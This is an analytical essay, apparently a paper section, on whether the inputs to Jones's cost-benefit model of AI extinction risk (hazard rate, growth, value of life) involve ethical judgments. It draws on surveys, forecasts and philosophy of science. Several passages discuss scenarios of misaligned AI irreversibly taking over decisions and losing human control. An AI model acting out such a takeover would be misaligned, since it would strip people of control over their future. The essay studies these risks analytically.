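The hazard rate δ in Jones's model is the yearly chance that AI kills everyone. Whether everyone will be dead by a certain date is a question of fact, so a dispute over how far one person's gain makes up for another's loss has no obvious place in estimating δ. One forecaster may think that extinction would be the worst possible event, and another that it would spare future people a great deal of suffering, but they can study the same evidence and put a probability on the same event.

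Other people can also check how good the two forecasters are. A common method, the Brier score, records an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between that result and the forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The penalty she should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

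She cannot change the last term, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is 10% and reports 30% to frighten people into action, she adds 0.04 to her expected penalty. Her ethics may give her a reason to exaggerate, but they do not affect how her report is scored.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. In March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5%. *The Economics of p(doom)* repeats a warning that these users can safely predict survival, since their points "won't matter if everybody dies". Anyone judging these forecasters has to rely on their record on other questions, which may be a poor guide to this one. This makes the estimate uncertain, but it doesn't make it an ethical judgement. The expectations and epistemic values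 that divided the sceptics from the concerned researchers in the adversarial collaboration don't make it one either.

So the probability of a sharply defined event seems to pass the test, but few estimates of AI risk concern such an event. A model also usually needs one figure, while the evidence is consistent with many.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Jones's event, the death of every human being, is about as precisely defined as an event can be. Writers who want to include outcomes that leave people alive need a word like "catastrophe". This is a thick concept, since it describes an event as large and hard to reverse and also condemns it. The fall of a monarchy may be a catastrophe to the court and a liberation to the peasants, even if both agree on everything that happened.

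*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) replaces the single word "catastrophe" with three outcomes: extinction, permanent loss of civilisation, and irreversible disempowerment. To avoid all three, humanity must survive and keep "sufficient civilizational capacity" and "meaningful agency". These phrases are more specific than "catastrophe", but somebody still has to judge how much capacity is sufficient and which choices are meaningful. Readers would disagree, for example, about whether a surviving population that farmed peacefully but never recovered modern medicine had avoided all three outcomes.

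Growiec and Prettner show how much Gan's definition, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, can differ from one based on how well people fare. In their model, AI that can do every job better than people arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the important decisions, with no way for humans to interfere, with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, a conflict develops later that nobody can correct with probability p₄. The chance of doom is

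p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Growiec and Prettner expect any takeover to be irreversible. But if the AI's goals are good and remain good, the result is the best outcome in their model, which they call "cornucopia". Gan has misaligned AI in mind, but his definition, taken literally, also covers cornucopia. Growiec and Prettner made up values of the four probabilities to match guesses by well-known people. Multiplying p₁ by p₂ gives the chance of a takeover in three of their scenarios.

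| Scenario | Chance of an irreversible takeover | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 25% | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 30% | 20% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 80% | 15% |

"Grok Will Know Better" describes two readers who agree about everything that might happen and how likely it is. One thinks that people must govern themselves, however well a machine might do it for them, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 80%. The other cares only about how well people live and would put it at 15%.

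It is also hard to say when control has been lost. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a research group that forecasts AI, points out that a takeover would probably happen in many steps. Loss of control could be dated from an early threshold, such as a company's chief executive no longer being able to switch off its data centre, or from a late one, such as the death of more than a billion people. The group prefers early thresholds because governments may be unable to intervene by the time AI crosses a late one. It concedes that early thresholds are still vague and may be harder to agree on.

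A precise definition can still contain a judgment about what matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a multi-round survey of 272 experts, who thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. A catastrophic outcome meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. At $10 million a life, the figure from which Jones derives his value of a year of life, $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths. The financial threshold is therefore a hundred times lower than the one for deaths. Anyone who thinks the two should be equivalent would want to change one of them, and the estimates would change too.

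### What the surveys asked

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and writers on AI risk often quote the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording of one question, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The outcome cannot be more likely from that one cause than from AI in general, so the higher figure probably comes from the wording, perhaps because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

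A third question asked about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome. Respondents who think permanent mass unemployment would be extremely bad can include it in their answer.

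Wording explains only part of the spread in such figures. The organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the question about extinction or disempowerment, and their audience gave a mean of 50.5%. The organisers had added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, but they also mention that people worried about AI were more likely to attend, and that AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

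People who repeat the estimates often drop the definitions. Scher and colleagues quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and the 10–25% chance that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave of something going wrong "on the scale of human civilization". What appear to be the same two figures are in Growiec and Prettner's table as estimates of p(doom), beside Eliezer Yudkowsky's 95%, which is a forecast that everyone will die. News reports do this too. In September 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Chivers (2026) quotes these words under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

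### What the definition does to the answer

Suppose AI carries a 1% chance per year of extinction and a separate 1% chance per year of a permanent loss of control that leaves everyone alive. Suppose also that utility is logarithmic and AI brings 10% growth. One modeller counts only extinction as the catastrophe and enters a hazard rate of 1%, so Jones's planner runs the AI for 40 years. Another modeller, with the same evidence and the same beliefs about both dangers, counts both as catastrophes and enters 2%, so the planner never switches the AI on.

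Neither 1% nor 2% is a neutral figure, because Jones's equation allows only one bad outcome and gives it the utility of death, which he sets at zero. Entering 2% therefore treats people who have lost control of their future as if they were dead, while entering 1% treats their loss of control as harmless.

A modeller could instead give life after a loss of control a utility of its own. Let s be the utility of a year of such a life as a share of the utility of a year today, and suppose that whichever disaster comes first settles the future. With the value of a year of life at 6, switching on the AI is worthwhile if

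1% × 6 + 1% × (1 − s) × 6 ≤ 10%,

which holds if s is at least one third. Above that level, the best running time is 30s − 10 years. If life under the AI were half as good as life today, the planner would run it for 5 years. If it were exactly as good as today, but without further growth, the planner would run it for 20. How people would live after losing control is partly a question of fact, but how much they would lose by no longer governing themselves is an ethical question.

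A modeller might keep the hazard rate technical by reporting a separate hazard for each kind of outcome and putting the judgment of how bad each one is into the utilities, where readers can see it and change it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also calls for calculations to keep the outcomes separate. Growiec and Prettner, by contrast, define doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment, but assume in their welfare calculations that a misaligned takeover kills everyone at once. Readers who compare the risk that is acceptable under the model with an estimate from the 2023 survey, which also counts disempowerment, are therefore treating disempowered people as dead.

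### Estimates without a record

Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from records of past fires, but there are no past cases of AI destroying humanity to learn from. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that estimates of such risks have to come mostly from modelling and expert judgment, which are less reliable.

Gan's headline figure shows how a judgment can pass from one work into another. His model uses a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed for 18 months, from when AI can do all of a company's coding to when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. He took the figure from a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which describes independent assessors arriving at it "for the sake of example". Gan warns that the numbers in his scenario are not estimates, and he also cites a lower figure from the forecasting group Samotsvety.

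Other numbers from 2026 are easier to trace to somebody's actual belief. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. Klainerman (2026), who thinks such predictions irresponsible, lists others in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, including one of about 50% and one of 70% within three years if there is no regulation. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the 2023 survey question. Their answers varied less than those of the human researchers, which ran from 0% to 100%, but the models learned from human writing, so their answers are not independent evidence.

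To use any of these figures in Jones's model, a modeller has to convert it to a yearly hazard. The last column of the table gives the result, assuming a constant hazard.

| Source | Event | Period | Probability | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | 5% (median) | Unknown |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100 | 25% | 0.37% |
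| Hubinger, 2026 | Death of all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Over 1.05% |
| AI Futures Project's example | Irreversible AI takeover | 18 months at full speed | 75% | 92% |

A hazard rate depends as much on the period as on the probability. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but restates it as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. A 10% risk over ten years is a hazard of about 1.05% a year, at which the logarithmic planner would run the AI for 35 years. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 is about 2.5% a year, at which the planner would not start. The restatement was a slip rather than a value judgment, but a reader who saw only the resulting hazard rate could not tell.

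Shendruk mainly objects that no data support such figures, which makes them easier to manipulate. A modeller who wanted a higher number for ethical reasons would have to ignore the records if there were plenty of them.

A constant hazard may also be the wrong kind of number. In Gan's model the hazard in any month is

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of having a model of the current ability in use, k is the danger of each step to a more capable one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it lowers the monthly danger from progress but not the total. It also means more months of living with each model, so it helps only if researchers use the time to learn how to make AI safer. In the full-speed scenario the monthly hazard begins at 0.0047 and has climbed to 1.20 by the time development finishes, and three quarters of the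 danger comes in the last three months. There is no single hazard rate of AI for an economist to look up. There is a hazard for a given pace and a given amount of safety research, and people with opposed ethics could still agree on that.

Gan's own conclusions hardly depend on the disputed 75%. He asks whether a regulator can both cap the monthly danger and limit the delay, and he reruns the scenario with probabilities of 25%, 10% and 5%. He sets the cap according to how much danger a year's delay can remove, so a lower probability lowers the cap in proportion and doesn't change the limits he derives on what a regulator can promise.

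### The cost of being wrong

Even with a fixed definition, a modeller must decide what to report when the evidence is weak. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision always involves ethics. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but evidence never proves a hypothesis. They have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

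Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decisions to others. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions in which errors have different consequences, so no single standard of proof would suit them all. A regulator deciding whether to license an AI and an investor deciding whether to buy shares in its maker can both use a 1.5% hazard rate, though a mistake would have very different consequences for each.

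Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that to report a probability of 1.5%, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 1.5%. But Jeffrey seems to be right that holding a belief with some confidence is different from accepting a claim about that confidence. A person can be fairly doubtful that it will rain without first accepting a theory about how doubtful she is. A more serious difficulty for the reply is that modellers make many choices before they have any probability to report.

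Heather Douglas described such choices in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether doubtful tissue on slides of rat livers was a tumour, and they counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. Counting doubtful cases as tumours raises more false alarms but misses fewer cancers. Any probability that a scientist calculates from the counts depends on those decisions, and whoever receives the probability usually can't undo them.

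Gan's model involves similar choices. He assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts, because an AI that people still controlled might help them control its successors. He also assumes that half of the danger comes from having powerful models and half from building stronger ones. Neither assumption is ethical in itself, and Gan considers alternatives in his appendices. But a modeller who worried more about understating the risk than overstating it could choose the more pessimistic assumption each time. If five such choices each raised the hazard by a fifth, the total would rise from 1% to about 2.5%, and Jones's planner with logarithmic utility would never start the AI, instead of running it for 40 years.

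Gregor Betz defended value-free science against this argument in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can hedge a claim, by giving a range or stating the assumptions it depends on, until it is as certain as the things people take for granted in daily life. They then don't need value judgments to decide whether to accept the risk of error, because that risk is no longer serious. For example, a scientist who doubts that the chance of catastrophe is 75% can say instead that it is 75% on certain assumptions, which is a matter of arithmetic. Gan hedges his results in this way when he warns that his numbers are not estimates.

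Hedging works better for a report than for a decision. Nobody could doubt that the hazard rate is between 0% and 10% a year, but a planner can't calculate a running time from that range. Narrowing it raises Douglas's problem again. Still, Betz's method answers much of the complaint that values are passed off as technical inputs, because readers who know the assumptions can challenge them.

Douglas's argument does not show that ethics must influence an estimate. Pathologists with identical values could also count tumours differently because of their training or eyesight. A modeller can settle open questions by asking only which answer is more likely to be true. The estimate fails the test for a purely technical parameter only when the evidence leaves a choice open and the modeller makes that choice by considering how bad each possible error would be.

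### One belief, several numbers

Suppose a modeller thinks the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2.5%, which gives a mean of 1.5%. With 10% growth, Jones's planner switches the AI on if the hazard is below 1.67%, so a modeller who enters the mean gets a recommendation to use AI. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs it for 6.7 years.

A more cautious modeller with the same evidence might enter 2.5% to avoid understating the danger, or give the higher figure 60% of the weight, which makes the mean 1.7%. Either way, the planner leaves the AI off. A weight of about 58% is enough to change the answer.

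Jeffrey would tell the modeller to report both possible hazard rates and their probabilities. The planner can then calculate the chance of surviving T years as the average of e^(−0.005T) and e^(−0.025T). With logarithmic utility, a planner who uses both rates runs the AI for about 13 years and accepts a 17% chance of extinction. This is almost twice as long as the mean rate suggested. Over longer runs, more of the chance of survival comes from the possibility that the AI is the safer kind, so the danger grows more slowly than a constant 1.5% rate implies. Reporting only the mean can therefore mislead the planner, even if it is calculated honestly and involves no ethical judgment.

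Reporting the distribution also removes a reason for the modeller to be cautious on the planner's behalf. Jones's rule multiplies the hazard by the value of a year of life, so it already accounts for how bad extinction would be. Entering 2.5% instead of 1.5% has the same effect on the decision to start as keeping 1.5% and raising the value of a year of life from 6 to 10. A modeller who raises the hazard because extinction would be so bad is therefore counting the loss twice. If the modeller thinks 6 understates the loss, that is a good reason to change the 6, but the change should not be presented as a belief about how dangerous AI is.

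But a planner can accept the distribution without maximising expected utility. A planner who wanted a policy that would be acceptable even if the higher hazard were true would leave the AI off, despite having the same information as the other planner. How cautious to be when the evidence is poor is an ethical question, but it is about how the planner should decide, not about the hazard rate. The distribution also leaves the source of the even split unexplained. The modeller may have reached it by dividing experts into two camps, and a different division would have given different weights.

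Surveys raise the same problem when someone needs a single figure for a whole group. In the 2023 survey, the mean was 16% and the median was 5%, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Both figures are correct, so a writer can quote the mean to alarm readers or the median to reassure them. Better reasons for choosing include which kind of average has been more accurate on questions with known answers. A writer who gives both figures and the spread of answers lets readers choose for themselves.

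### The estimate and the limit

How much risk to accept is a different question from how much risk exists. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments might forbid any AI company to impose more than a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at this cap for a year would impose a risk of about 11%, and three such companies together about 30%. The group calls the cap "enormously high" and notes that the United States aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk, spread over the hours of the month, is about 14,000 times that hourly limit, and an existential catastrophe would be far worse than a plane crash.

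The AI Futures Project chose the figure by asking what the United States could achieve alone without losing its lead over China. In its example, a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of takeover, and a system of independent risk assessment reduces this to about 40%. How far a slower pace would reduce the danger and how soon China would catch up are questions of fact, but whether staying ahead justifies a 40% chance of takeover is a value judgment.

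Jones's rule gives a much stricter limit. With the value of a year of life at 6, a company at the cap would have to raise growth above 72% a year to justify the risk. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and call a risk of that size unacceptable whatever AI might bring. They argue that other industries, such as nuclear power, take stringent precautions against much smaller dangers. Growiec and Prettner decline to estimate p(doom) and ask what risk a planner would tolerate. With AI raising growth to 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would tolerate a risk of 45% with logarithmic utility. At a curvature of 1.5 the figure is 0.28% (their text gives 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028), and at a curvature of 2 it is about 0.001%. Planners who agreed that the risk was 10% would therefore accept it with logarithmic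 utility and reject it at the higher curvatures.

Setting a limit on risk openly involves value judgments. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says it requires "thorny normative judgments" about the worth of a human life, the claims of future generations, and how cautious to be under high uncertainty. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

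Enforcing a limit also affects the estimates, though. A company's plans may depend on whether assessors put its risk at 0.9% or 1.1% a month. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for low figures, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that thresholds create an incentive to produce them. Jeffrey's reply to Rudner is also less helpful here, because somebody has to accept or reject the claim that the company is under the cap, rather than just consider its probability.

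Suppose the assessors think a company's monthly risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.3%. The mean is 0.9%, so the company passes if the law compares the mean with the 1% cap. It fails if the law requires the assessors to be 95% sure that the risk is below 1%. Lawmakers can choose either rule in advance, after a public argument about which mistake would be worse. If they write only "1%" into the law, the assessors must make that choice themselves, and the public will see their choice only as an estimate of risk.

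## Can the growth boost be purely technical?

The growth boost g, the yearly growth of consumption per person while the AI runs, looks easier to defend as purely technical than the hazard rate. Economic growth has a long record, and forecasters can soon check their predictions for next year, whereas nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against past extinctions. Statistical offices publish rules about which purchases to count and how to add them up, and among people who accept those rules, a forecast of 5% is either right or wrong. An environmentalist who wants the economy to shrink and an investor who wants it to boom should make the same forecast from the same evidence.

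But somebody had to choose the rules, just as somebody had to choose the age below which a death counts as premature. The growth rate can depend heavily on which rules they chose.

### Three growth rates from the same purchases

A hypothetical society buys only food and software. In one year it buys 90 units of food and 10 of software, all at $1 a unit. The next year it buys 90 units of food, still at $1, and 20 of software, now at $0.25. Consumption growth depends on which year's prices statisticians use to value the extra software. The last column of the table shows how long Jones's planner would run an AI that sustained each growth rate, assuming logarithmic utility and a hazard rate of 1%.

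| Prices used | Consumption in year 1 | Consumption in year 2 | Growth | Years of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $100 | $110 | 10% | 40 |
| New prices | $92.50 | $95 | 2.7% | 0 |
| Geometric mean of the two results | – | – | 6.3% | Under 5 |

American statisticians use the geometric mean, which here is the square root of 1.10 × 1.027. Three economists who agreed on every purchase and price could therefore give the planner three different recommendations.

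This does not yet make g an ethical number, because one of the economists may be closer to the truth. Trammell (2026) explains in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that real growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by the share of spending on each. Software's share falls from 10% to about 5% during the year, so using either the initial or the final share for the whole change is inaccurate. Trammell shows that an exact answer exists if everyone has the same tastes and these are homothetic, meaning that people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are.

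The purchases in the example are consistent with such tastes. One formula that fits them is

U = 1 / (0.81/food + 0.01/software),

which doubles whenever both quantities double. It gives 100 in the first year and 105.3 in the second, so growth was 5.3%, and the planner should leave the AI off. Other homothetic tastes also fit the two years of purchases, but they all put growth between 2.7% and 10%. Statisticians could narrow this range by recording prices and purchases more often. While these assumptions hold, choosing an index is a matter of accuracy, and ethics has nothing to do with it.

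Measuring the price of AI raises similar problems. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured the price of text and code services between January 2025 and July 2026 in two ways. Prices fell about 7% a year when Zhu tracked each existing model, but about 40% when Zhu compared models of equal ability, because new models are better but cost about as much as the old ones. The second figure ranges from about 29% to 59%, depending on how Zhu treats errors in the ability scores and which benchmarks link the scale. These are disputes about evidence and method, and views about inequality or extinction can't settle them.

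The weights can matter much more for AI than for the software in the example. McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimates that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and that its quality-adjusted output was growing by roughly 2,600% a year. Suppose a sector growing this fast made up 1% of consumption, spending on it doubled in a year, and nothing else changed. Total consumption would grow by 26% at the old prices and by 1.9% at the new ones.

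### When a convention becomes ethical

Trammell thinks an exact answer requires people to have common and homothetic tastes, and that they obviously don't. Elon Musk, for example, spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. Without such tastes, measured growth depends on the order in which changes happen and need not follow well-being at all.

In one of Trammell's examples, the quantity of food grows by 5% a year until somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets then grows by only 1% a year. People are better off, since they have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music too. But they gradually spend more of their money on music, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. With a hazard rate of 0.5%, Jones's planner needs growth of 3% to keep the AI on. Growth would stay above 3% if the AI improved only farming, but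 would eventually fall below it if the AI also brought people music.

In such cases no further evidence will reveal the true growth rate, so statisticians have to adopt a convention. The choice is value-laden by Ohnesorge's standard, because it can decide whether society risks extinction. But people with different ethics might still agree on a convention because it suits the question. Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of today's consumption, so a modeller could measure growth the same way, by asking how much larger someone's present budget would have to be, at today's prices, to be as good as what the AI would provide. For one person, the answer depends on that person's preferences, which an economist could study without judging whether they are good.

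For a whole society, the modeller also has to decide how much each person counts. Suppose ten people made the purchases in the example. One bought 18 units of food and all the software, and the others bought 8 units of food each. At the old prices, the first person's consumption rises by 36%, from $28 to $38, and the others' consumption stays the same. Total consumption grows by 10%, which gives 40 years of AI use. The average of the ten individual growth rates is 3.6%, which gives no years of AI use.

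Economists call the usual weights plutocratic because they count every dollar equally, which gives the software buyer 3.5 times the weight of each of the others. Democratic weights count every person equally. We cannot tell from the receipts which weights are right. A modeller measuring how much the market has expanded has good reason to count dollars. But a planner deciding whether to put ten lives at risk needs a reason to give one of the ten more say than the rest.

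### What to count as output

AI speeds up some stages of work far more than others, so estimates of its effect depend on which stage's output researchers measure. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a whole task alone.

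| Measure of output | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

People still review the code and decide when a product is ready, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this work. In their model, even unlimited automatic coding would raise the number of finished products by only a limited amount. Eastwood adds in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate the effect of the most autonomous agents on releases, because those agents cannot release software themselves.

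The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find good ones. The researchers could not tell which, and they did not study the software that companies write for their own use.

Since g is the growth of consumption, 180% is the wrong figure for it, and using it would be a mistake rather than an ethical judgment. The 30% is closer, though a release that nobody uses adds nothing to consumption.

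Harder cases concern what statisticians count. National accounts include a meal cooked in a restaurant but not the same meal cooked at home, and they largely miss the benefit of free software. Trammell describes a project that asks people how much money they would accept to give up a free product for a while. Their answers put a price on the product, but a rich person will usually ask for more than a poor one, so the total again gives richer people more weight. Other questions about what to count have little to do with ethics. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss the value that Nvidia and similar firms create by designing chips that are made and sold abroad.

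### How far forecasts differ

The distance between writing code and publishing software also helps explain why economists disagree about how much AI will raise growth. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%. The article attributes this range to disagreements over which jobs AI can do, how much regulation and habit will slow its use, and whether it can automate invention. The answers to these questions don't depend on whether growth is good.

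Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the US economy. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2%. Economists expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050 if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Karger and colleagues also mention more extreme estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Anton Korinek has modelled an economy where productivity grows by more than 18% a year.

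In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate growth in 2030 under three sets of assumptions about what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much work it takes over. The last column of the table divides each growth rate by 6 to give the highest hazard rate at which Jones's planner would switch the AI on.

| Forecast or scenario | Yearly growth | Highest acceptable hazard |
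|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest change | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Karger and colleagues, median forecast | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial change | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme change | 15.4% | 2.6% |

These growth rates are for total output, not consumption per person, so the comparison is rough. Still, at a hazard rate of 1%, only the extreme scenario would justify using the AI. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will improve. Dasgupta could fairly cite this as a case of economists arguing over facts.

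Someone can accept a growth forecast and still reject how a planner uses it. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue for a post-growth economy, which would aim for human well-being within environmental limits instead of rising GDP. They fear that explosive growth, which they treat as one possible result of AI, would be catastrophic for the environment. They could agree with an enthusiast that output will grow by 15% a year, yet refuse to enter that figure in the planner's model as the benefit of AI. How much pollution the growth would cause is a factual question, but how much the loss of a forest matters, apart from its use to people, is an ethical one.

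### Who receives the growth

Jones's model gives everyone the same consumption, so one growth rate applies to both each person and the average. Suppose that AI raises the consumption of half the population from 1 to 4 and leaves the other half at 1. Average consumption rises from 1 to 2.5. With logarithmic utility, the average utility gain is half of log 4, which equals log 2, so the planner values the change as if everyone's consumption had doubled. With a curvature of 2, the planner values it as if everyone's consumption had risen to only 1.6.

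If the change takes ten years, average consumption grows by 9.2% a year, but the logarithmic planner considers this only as good as everyone's consumption growing by 6.9% a year. At a hazard rate of 1%, a planner who uses the average runs the AI for more than 34 years, and one who uses the 6.9% rate runs it for about 13. Both planners have the same forecast of what will happen to each half of the population.

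Modellers can build a concern for equality into the growth figure. *GAGI* (2026) adjusts GDP per person in seven rich countries for inflation and for inequality, using the Gini coefficient. From 2010 to 2026, the adjusted index is below ordinary GDP per person in every country, and the gap has widened since 2022. Readers can at least see from the name that the figure includes a judgment about inequality, but the designers still had to decide how much a rise in the Gini coefficient should lower the index. A modeller who wants to keep g technical could forecast growth separately for each group and leave the weighting to the planner.

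Separate forecasts would be very informative in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but total wages are almost unchanged, so nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. The wages of office and professional workers, taken together, are 31% lower, and about 18% of those workers are unemployed.

Growth may also take a long time to reach other countries. Output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). If growth from AI spread as unevenly, people in Mali would face the same risk of extinction as people in Britain from the start, but would wait much longer for the higher incomes.

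### Could the winners pay the losers?

An economist can defend using average growth with the Kaldor-Hicks compensation test, because whenever total consumption rises, the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), written by AI agents except for Chen's preface, applies the test to AI. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half. In the bad case, the typical household's share of the total halves. If the household starts with 70 out of 100, it ends with 52.5 out of 150, while the owners of private AI companies go from 30 to 97.5. The owners gain 67.5 and the household loses 17.5, so the owners could compensate the household almost four times over. The paper therefore calls AI development "socially efficient", even though the household is a quarter poorer.

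A household that is very averse to risk may prefer to block such an AI, even if blocking it permanently lowers the household's consumption by 1% and a good outcome is more than twice as likely as a bad one. Nobody has promised to compensate the household, and it cannot buy shares in the private companies that would profit. Chen warns in the preface that this result holds only if the model leaves out extinction. In the model, extinction has a utility of zero and every level of consumption has a negative utility, so extinction counts as an improvement. Jones adds the constant ū to his utility function to avoid this.

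Compensation could be affordable in practice. In one of the paper's cases, total consumption rises tenfold but the household's consumption halves. If the government taxed the owners' consumption at 30% and wasted 27% of the proceeds, the household would consume 3.5 times as much as it did originally. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in their extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep the incomes of office and professional workers where they would have been without AI. They add that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent.

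A planner who enters average growth gets the same running time whether or not anyone makes these payments. Two people who both expect the government to do nothing would therefore want different figures for g if one thinks the possibility of payment is enough and the other thinks only actual payment counts. Nobody can compensate people after they die. At most, people can receive something in advance for bearing a risk of death, which is what Jones's value of a year of life is meant to measure.

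### Income and length of life

Even when everyone's income rises equally, income may be a poor guide to how well people live. Sen gave an example in *Development as Freedom* (1999), using figures from around 1990. Black Americans had many times the income of people in China or the southern Indian state of Kerala, even after adjusting for prices. But Black American men were less likely to reach old age than men in either place. Black American women were about as likely to reach old age as women in China, and less likely than women in Kerala.

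China and the United States have both changed a great deal since then, so the comparison is out of date, but it shows that people with much higher incomes can have shorter lives. Sen thought the difference depended partly on medical care, public health, schooling and the level of violence, which a society can improve without first becoming rich. A planner therefore cannot work out from a growth forecast how much longer people will live.

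Jones's richer model lets a modeller enter AI's effect on death rates separately from its effect on growth. The simple model doesn't include death rates, so a modeller who expects AI to cure diseases must either ignore the cures or raise g to allow for them. If she raises g, it is no longer a forecast of consumption growth, and its size depends on how much consumption she thinks a longer life is worth.

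## Can the utility of life be purely technical?

Economists usually estimate how much consumption a longer life is worth from people's choices. Many workers take a slightly more dangerous job for slightly higher pay, which shows how much money they want in return for a small extra risk of death. This method is the best reason for treating v, the value of a year of life, as purely technical. Economists who disagree about whether every life is sacred can study the same wages and accident records and should find the same exchange rate between money and risk.

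Economists call this rate the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each wants $1,000 more pay for it. On average one of them will die, and together they receive $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. None of them has agreed to die for that sum. The life is called "statistical" because nobody knows in advance which worker will die.

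Jones uses $10 million as the value of life for a 40-year-old American who can expect to live another 40 years. Dividing by 40 gives $250,000 a year, from which he derives a v of about 6.

### What wage studies can measure

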